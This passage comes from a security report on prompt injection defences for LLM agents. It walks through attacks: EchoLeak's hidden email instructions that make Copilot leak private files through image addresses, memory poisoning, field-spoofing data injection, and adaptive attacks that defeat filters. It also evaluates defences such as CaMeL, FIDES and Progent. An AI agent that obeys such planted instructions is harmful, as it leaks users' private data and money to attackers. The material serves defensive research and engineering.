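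Software should assign a document's reliability tier based on the account or channel it came through, never on its text. Lu's poisoned documents cite invented authorities, so a model that judges reliability by reading could easily place them in a higher tier. Account age, which Wikipedia relies on heavily, would be a weak basis for the top tier.

The main drawback of source tiers is that the agent can miss information. If the reset address changed this morning and the approved page still has the old one, the agent will give the old one even if a colleague has posted the correction. For passwords and payments, relying on the approved page is still usually better than trusting whoever posted last. For a question about the canteen menu, the agent might as well search everything. None of the experiments above tested source tiers, so it is uncertain how often they would withhold a useful answer.

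### EchoLeak and permission checks

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal private data from it by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack (CVE-2025-32711), largely from Aim Labs' account.

An email to an employee contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the search could fetch the email and private files into the same context. Copilot then followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

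Three protections failed along the way:

- A classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- A list of approved sites for loading images included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft had fixed a related Copilot flaw in July 2024. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), that attack also started with an email but needed the employee to click a link.

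Throughout the attack, Copilot could read only what the employee could read. This limit did not prevent the attack because the employee was entitled to read both the outsider's email and the private files. Permission checks cannot stop a malicious document from influencing what an assistant does with another document the same user may read. They are still essential, because without them any employee could ask an assistant for the salary list. They should run before the search so that forbidden passages never reach the model.

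The check also has to cover everyone who will see the answer. Otherwise, private files can end up in public, as they did in GitLost. For example, an assistant that answers in a channel shared with a supplier should search only what the supplier is allowed to read.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content apart from internal documents to stop EchoLeak. One version they suggest marks outside text with tags and tells the model not to obey it, but David C's objection that the tags are just more text applies here. A structural version would block the software from putting an outsider's email and private files into the same context. Copilot could then summarise the email or search the files, but it could not draft a reply to a customer from an internal price list. Information-flow tracking, which follows data by its origin and limits where it can go, is meant to avoid some of that loss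 of function.

The other option is to block the route by which stolen data leaves, which the last two protections should have done. That route can be difficult to monitor when the assistant runs on someone else's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The stolen data left directly from the servers running the agent, so the victim's company might have seen nothing unusual on its own network.

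### Poisoned memories

Agents increasingly keep a memory, a database of notes from earlier tasks that they search before starting a new one. It usually has no human editor. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack on memory into three stages: the agent has to store the attacker's material, retrieve it during a later task, and act on it.

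Earlier tests sometimes made the first stage unrealistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a single chance. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna work through 93 sequences of tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and added the attacker's instructions to one tool result in the first task. They tested five memory systems this way, then repeated the tests after another model had optimised the instructions for each system. The table shows how often the agent stored some of the poison and how often it carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task.

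| Memory system | Poison stored | Acted on later | Acted on later, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% |

Graphiti stored nearly all of the poison but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti's search returned short extracted facts that left the poison out. This looks more like a lucky side effect than a defence, and even a weak attack had many chances because the sequences had up to 35 tasks.

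Monitoring the agent only when it first reads the poisoned text would miss many of these attacks. With the optimised instructions, the Graphiti agent obeyed in the first task 4% of the time, but it acted on them later in 30% of the sequences.

Harmless memories can reduce how often a system retrieves poisoned ones. In a separate test with tasks from several areas, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. All five systems retrieved the poison less often than in the same test without those conversations. Letta's agent never acted on the poison, but Memora's still did at least once in 45% of sequences.

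Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may write a new note about what it did, and that note carries the instruction forward. In the main test with optimised attacks, between 37% and 63% of poisoned retrievals included one of these later notes, depending on the system. The company would have to trace these notes, as it would with tools copied from a malicious skill.

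Yang and colleagues did not test defences. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks, and that storing and retrieving memories more freely makes agents both more capable and more exposed to attack. Source tiers seem the most promising remedy, provided that the agent's summaries keep the tier of their source. If an outsider's email says that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a new address, a note recording this should keep the email's tier, even though the agent wrote the note.

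Applied strictly, this rule would put most of an agent's memory in the lowest tier, because most tasks involve some outside text. The agent could still use those notes for harmless purposes, such as remembering which format a customer prefers. It would have to ask the user before following a note that sends data or money somewhere new. Software should enforce that step, because the model has already read the note and may have been influenced by it.

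## Filters and trained resistance against attackers who adapt

An agent that answers bug reports or customers' emails has to read text from strangers, whatever tier the company assigns it. Defences can mark this text, filter it or train the model to resist attacks in it. Many stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but most of those did far worse when other researchers designed attacks against them.

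### Marking text and training models

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the marking runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each version, the developer explains the marking in the prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

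Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks worked. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered GPT-3.5's scores, though not GPT-4's.

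The tests used 2023 models and very simple attacks. Hines and colleagues also warned that an attacker who learns which delimiters a developer uses can imitate them, and that datamarking may not suit code.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in Google's tests, spotlighting's symbols helped mainly by breaking up the tokens in an attack's text. That would make the defence weaker in some languages. It also suggests that the model had not learned which text to distrust, so an attacker might find wording that works despite the symbols.

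Some defences train the model to distinguish the developer's instructions from outside text. *StruQ* (2024) introduced software that puts the two in separate marked fields, and a model trained to follow only the instructions in the developer's field. The software also deletes anything in the outside text that imitates the field markers. Unlike the separation in a parameterised query, this separation depends on the model's training.

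*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers. For example, the instruction might ask for a Python function, while the data field describes a test for prime numbers. Software adds an unrelated question about dinosaurs to the data, and the model learns to prefer an answer that contains the function over one that discusses dinosaurs. Software can make such pairs by joining existing texts, so nobody has to label them. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success rates of handwritten attacks and one strong automated attack to around zero.

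Neither method helps when the attacker can write in the instruction field. *Takedown* (2025) makes this point about coding agents, which take instructions from rules files and tool descriptions. Even a model that separated the two fields perfectly would have obeyed the hostile rules files in GitInject if the software had put them in the instruction field.

### Filters for text and for code

A prompt injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each document, and other software withholds those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

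Code is harder to filter, because an attack on a model that reads code may contain no instruction. A misleading variable name can be enough to make a model call unsafe code safe. A short malicious passage can also disappear in a file's average score. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, therefore split each file into its grammatical parts and examine the comments, the quoted text, the names and any conspicuous code with little connection to the rest of the program. Each part goes through up to three checks:

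1. Fixed rules look for known attack phrases, invisible characters and suspiciously disconnected code.
2. A small language model on the defender's machine measures how improbable the part's text is, compared with harmless parts of the same kind.
3. The software replaces the part with something neutral and measures how much the small model's prediction changes. A large change suggests that the part was steering the model.

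If a part fails one check, the software skips the later, slower checks for that part. It then removes or neutralises the suspicious parts in the copy that the main model reads, without changing the repository.

CodeSentinel's F1 score, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, averaged 0.80 across six kinds of attack, compared with 0.70 for the best of three earlier filters. CodeSentinel reduced the attack success rate from 18.3% to 5.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, from 24.1% to 8.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.1% to 7.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So about a third of the attacks that had worked without the filter still got through.

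It also damaged some harmless code. On one benchmark of short programming problems, the share that a model solved fell by about six percentage points, to 90%. On a test of code completion in repositories, the exact-match score fell from 100% to 67%. Cheng and colleagues attribute that drop to superficial changes in the text. Even a change as small as a renamed variable would bother a developer in a patch, though perhaps not in a summary of the code.

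Cheng and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to get around the third check, which lowered the detection score from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74. They label this score AUROC in a table but F1 in the text. If it is AUROC, it is the chance that the filter ranks a randomly chosen malicious part above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.62 is poor, since guessing would score 0.5.

### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

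Researchers often measure such defences with AgentDojo, one of the simulators that GitInject compared with live tests. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

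40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to check whether the email went out or the money moved, because the injection might also fool a language model acting as judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases.

In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced that to 8%. The 8% figure applies only to the attacks included in the benchmark. A filter that blocked the exact wording of those attacks would lower the rate to 0%, but an attacker could defeat it by rephrasing one sentence.

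Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defence. But several developers tested their defences only against the attacks supplied with AgentDojo.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers from the model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

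In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the defended system's responses and revised the most promising attempts. One version used a language model in its search and could make up to 800 attempts per case. Another trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

The trained defences failed almost completely. MetaSecAlign, a later model based on SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack worked against StruQ in every case tested. The two jailbreak defences also failed, with attacks succeeding 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

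Data Sentinel tests a document by asking a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model fails, it treats the document as an attack. Data Sentinel's developers reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time.

The remaining defences can be added to any model, so Nasr and colleagues tested each with several models. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON raises an alarm, because the user's request can't have caused the call.

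The table shows the results on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
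| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded on the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a useless filter on that model with only the fixed attack would have measured perfect protection.

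PIGuard stopped the most attacks on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. Spotlighting did not reduce task completion. It hardly protected Gemini, but it lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

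People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because hundreds of them worked on the problem and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

These attackers could see each filter's verdict and confidence score as they searched, whereas someone who opens a GitHub issue usually sees only what the agent does next. But an attacker can often test an attack on a private copy of the system, as Khan did with Cline's workflow, and then needs only one public attempt. An attacker who doesn't know which filter a project uses has a harder job, but open-source projects tend to publish their workflows, so the filter rarely stays secret.

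Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked in most of their scenarios.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Attacks succeeded much less often in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, with the attacker's text in places such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

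The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on coding agents worked least often, at 2.5%, versus 4.8% for agents that used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training because they came from real coding sessions.

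These rates are compatible with the 90% and more in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of up to 800 automated attempts worked, whereas Dziemian and colleagues measured the share of all attempts that worked. The competition also required attackers to conceal the attack. But they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and vendors had switched off their filters at the organisers' request. The results therefore measure the models' own resistance under conditions that favour the attacker.

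The 17-fold gap between the best and worst models is still informative, because roughly equal numbers of people attacked most of the models. A model's score on a hard science test was a poor predictor of its resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training matters more than general ability. However, training a model to resist injections does not guarantee a good result. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, was one of four open models tested, and they found that group generally less robust.

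An attack that beats a strong model is likely to beat the others too. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Most attackers would therefore need to practise on the strong model itself, which anyone can pay to use.

### What a 0.5% rate means over 200 attempts

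If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

One person could make 200 attempts in a few days, and a program could make them in minutes. If an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day, attackers can easily hide these attempts among them.

Real attempts are not independent, and the 0.5% success rate is an average over very different scenarios. People beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, the success rate in those 13 would have been about 1.4%, and 200 attempts would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can choose among many projects will look for one that resembles those 13 scenarios.

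### What a 99% detector means when attacks are rare

Filters have the opposite problem, because nearly everything they examine is harmless. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million documents there are 100 malicious ones, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

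99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

At 10,000 documents a day, a reviewer would have to read about 100 false alarms to find one attack. After a week of this, most people would probably stop reading carefully. If the software instead deleted every flagged document automatically, the project would lose 1% of its legitimate bug reports.

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Both detectors would flag about 98 of the malicious documents and only 100 of the harmless ones, so nearly half of the documents that both flagged would be malicious. But detectors trained on similar examples are likely to make similar mistakes, and the attacks of Nasr and colleagues still worked against several safeguards combined.

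### The case for layers

Those who favour layered defences accept that every filter can fail. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) argues that structural limits can fail too. For instance, a coding agent that cannot use the terminal can still write a harmful command into a source file, and the command runs when the developer starts the program. A filter might catch that file. A project can also add a filter today, in front of a model it did not train and cannot change, whereas redesigning an agent's permissions may take months and remove useful functions.

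Filters do stop common attacks. With Gemini, MELON and PIGuard each cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero, and many real attackers will only copy attacks they find online. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful, though limited.

Some filters hinder attackers more than others. In attacks on Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before the search first succeeded from 13 to 46, while spotlighting raised it only to 14. In attacks on GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised it from 58 to 110. These medians leave out the cases in which the search never succeeded. Making 46 attempts is only slightly harder than making 13 for an attacker who can rehearse in private. The extra attempts matter if each one has to appear in a public issue, where a maintainer may notice the failures.

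In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. People still found 69 attacks that beat MELON across all the models, so it mainly stopped the less skilled or less patient participants. That is useful to a project whose attackers are mostly opportunists, provided it can tolerate losing the legitimate tasks that MELON breaks.

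A model that resists injections well is probably the layer that disrupts honest users least, since it blocks none of their documents. A filter disrupts them less if it sends flagged documents to an agent without tools, or holds them for a maintainer, instead of discarding them. With a 1% false alarm rate, one honest reporter in a hundred would then get a slower or less thorough reply.

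## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data away from an agent's decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. A model decides what the agent will do before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written, and ordinary software then holds the agent to that decision. The design therefore does not depend on recognising malicious text or on a model that resists it.

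### Two models and an interpreter

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant between a model that has tools and a model that reads untrusted text. CaMeL builds on that split. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fixes which tools the agent calls and how the result of one call feeds into the next.
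- The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and files and extracts values from them, such as a name or a date. It has no tools, and the planner never sees its output.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call it compares these labels with a set of policies, which are small rules written in code, and allows or refuses the call.

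The interpreter's labels are a form of information-flow tracking, which is decades older than language models. The main rule is that a value computed from two others inherits the restrictions of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write it with sets. If z is computed from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

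Suppose Ana, Bob and Carol can read the meeting notes, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read the price list. Only Bob and Carol can read a summary of both documents, and anyone who could edit either document may have influenced the summary.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison works through an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program with five steps:

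1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Email the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes adds a paragraph telling the agent to send every file in the company's drive to an outside address. The paragraph may well mislead the quarantined model that reads it, but that model can't send anything. The planner has already finished the program and never reads the paragraph, and none of the program's five steps sends the whole drive. The attacker can't change this by rewording the paragraph, no matter how many times they try.

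A subtler attack leaves the program unchanged but replaces Bob's address with the attacker's. All five steps run as planned, and the document goes to the attacker unless a policy stops step 5. Willison's original proposal had this vulnerability, which CaMeL's labels are meant to fix.

How well they close it depends on the policy. A rule that documents may go only to people entitled to read them stops the attacker if the document has a restricted list of readers, but not if somebody marked it as readable by anyone. A rule that recipients' addresses must come from a trusted source stops the attacker in either case, but it also blocks sending the document to the real Bob, because his address comes from the same notes and carries the same label. The agent then has to ask the user, who has to notice if the address is wrong.

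Somebody has to write these rules for every tool and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this among its limitations, along with the risk that people who see too many approval requests will start agreeing to all of them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions, and policies that ordinary users must think about make him "deeply nervous". A company can avoid some of the trouble by writing the rules centrally and having the agent take addresses from the staff directory, but customers and suppliers are not in that directory.

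### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define CaMeL's main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. An agent has it if every run stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The agent may choose among the plan's existing branches based on untrusted data, but that data can't add a new branch. CaMeL also enforces its policies on each tool call, so the full guarantee is only as strong as those policies.

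CaMeL's security also depends on which inputs it treats as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an attacker gets a user to paste hostile text into a request, that text is labeled as trusted from the start. The trust in tool descriptions matters more for shared resources, because a malicious plugin comes with its own description, which the planner reads before it writes the program. CaMeL therefore offers no protection if a company installs a malicious plugin.

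*The LLMbda Calculus* (a formal study of agents published in 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence of a branch that the program doesn't take. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter never runs the line that attaches the email's label. The value "no" then looks trusted, although the email's author controlled it.

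*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks permissions through a programming language's type system. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without splitting the agent into a planner and a quarantined model.

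### Completed tasks, attacks and running cost

Narisetty and colleagues give the developers' results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The lower completion rate and a bill almost three times as large seem acceptable for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photos.

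Other researchers have confirmed the security result more clearly than the utility result. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on all 629 of AgentDojo's original attack cases, and none succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The researchers had to connect it to the benchmark through an adapter, which may explain part of the shortfall, but 30% is so far below 77% that anyone considering CaMeL should measure utility on their own tasks and model.

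*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, with newly generated attacks. On at least four of the five models tested, fewer than 5% of the attacks succeeded against either defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that hardly anyone has tested defences of this kind against attackers who adapt to them. Many filters looked better than they were because they had not been tested this way. The warning applies fully to CaMeL's policies and to the values that the quarantined model extracts. It applies less to the fixed plan, because CaMeL protects the plan by limiting what the planner can see, and that protection doesn't depend on test results.

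### Attacks that leave the plan alone

An attacker who can't change the plan can still corrupt its results. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent still calls the right tools in the right order, so a policy that lets messages contain outside text would not block the empty summary from being sent. If the instruction instead makes the model write that a supplier has changed its bank account, the colleague may send money to the attacker.

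*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested a more technical version. Tools often return records with several fields, such as a message's sender and its text. The attacker writes text that imitates the punctuation between fields, so that a model mistakes part of the message for a separate field that the attacker cannot edit. These attacks succeeded against CaMeL 23.1% of the time, even though the researchers had extended its policies to cover the agent's final answer. They succeeded 40.7% of the time against another defence that fixes the plan in advance. CaMeL's labels do help, but 23.1% is high for a design that had stopped every attack in the original benchmark.

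An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for interruptions such as cookie notices. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice and an attack on the pixels of the image both got past the added checks. A check that requires two models to agree on what is on the screen did not reliably catch either attack, and it raised the token overhead from 1.88× to 6.57×.

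### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

CaMeL's planner can prepare for predictable choices, such as whether the notes name one document or two, but not for a request like "do everything on my to-do list", because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) handles more of these tasks by letting the model choose its next step after each result. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but FIDES then labels all its later decisions untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions, such as payments, that have this label.

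The main model can avoid opening the variable by sending a narrow question to a quarantined model. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model first answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it fills in a form with the date and participants, and the form goes to the calendar without the main model reading it. A choice from a list of m options carries at most log₂ m bits of information, so an attacker can pass at most one bit to the main model through a yes or no answer. That is enough to cause an unwanted meeting but not to give the main model a new instruction.

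Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, though without the restricted answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
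| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Team chat | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against either agent with policies. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the tasks the policies had blocked. Without the policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES. FIDES's losses in task completion are much larger than those CaMeL's developers report, but the evaluations also used different models, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks when it used OpenAI's o1.

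Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because it can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. Letting the model plan as it goes also uses more tokens. In the computer-use experiments, a version built on FIDES had a token overhead of 29.6× because it sent the whole history to the planner at every step.

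AgentDojo may understate the problem, because many of its tasks let an agent plan most of its steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on tasks that require more replanning. With every defence that used GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did undefended.

### Progent and the Rule of Two

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent may call, and with which arguments, without changing the agent's design. In one example, the agent may search for one particular email, read the 20 most recent ones, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages only to that user. Progent blocks every other call, including any attempt to send an email. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones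 did not. If so, the change needs approval, as 6% of changes did in the AgentDojo tests. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. But in that test the researchers automatically approved every change to the rules, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% is weak evidence of how well the approval step works. Most of the reduction came from the initial rules, which a model wrote before reading any untrusted text. Without later changes, those rules reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model and wrote an adaptive attack aimed at Progent, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack and treat the result as a single data point.

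The request about Bob shows a gap in automatic approval. The first rules can't contain his address, because the agent hasn't read the notes yet. If they forbid all emails, adding the address expands the agent's permissions, and a person sees the change. If they allow emails to anyone, restricting them to the address in the notes counts as narrowing those permissions and takes effect automatically, even when the address is the attacker's. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and this may be one of them. A careful company would still start Progent with no permission to send email.

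Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler and needs no new software. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, normally with a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft, but it also covers an agent that does damage without sending data out, provided the company counts its codebase and handbook as sensitive systems. The rule does not distinguish safe emails from dangerous ones.

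The designs treat the altered address in Bob's case quite differently:

| Design | What it restricts | When the attacker replaces Bob's address |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The agent's plan, and where labelled data may go | A policy on recipients or readers has to stop the email |
| FIDES | What the agent may do after reading untrusted text, and where private data may go | A policy that requires a trusted recipient has to stop it |
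| Progent | Which tools and arguments the agent may use | A person sees the address only if the rules did not already allow it |
| Rule of Two | The combination of powers in one session | A person has to approve the email |

Every row ends with a policy or a person, because the software has no independent source for Bob's address. Progent and the Rule of Two are much easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, though, which requires developers to rebuild the agent around the interpreter.

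### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch information about job applicants from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user, followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

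The researchers had configured no policies. A policy limiting recipients to a fixed list would have prevented the leak, but one requiring the address to come from a trusted source probably would not have, because the third agent treated everything in its instructions as trusted.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted data separately, and the data keeps its label when it reaches the next agent. In their tests on several models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL, so the gap rarely mattered in this benchmark. Multi-CaMeL also reduced utility, but only modestly for the strongest models. A company whose issue-sorting agent writes assignments for a bug-fixing agent should still close the gap, because a stranger's bug report would otherwise reach the second agent as a trusted instruction.

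Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so it may reject the last step of a long task after the agent has done all the others. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it starts. It can also enforce rules about the order of actions, for example that nobody disconnects a computer from the network until the security team has approved it. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the failure and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

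### Following a repository's build instructions

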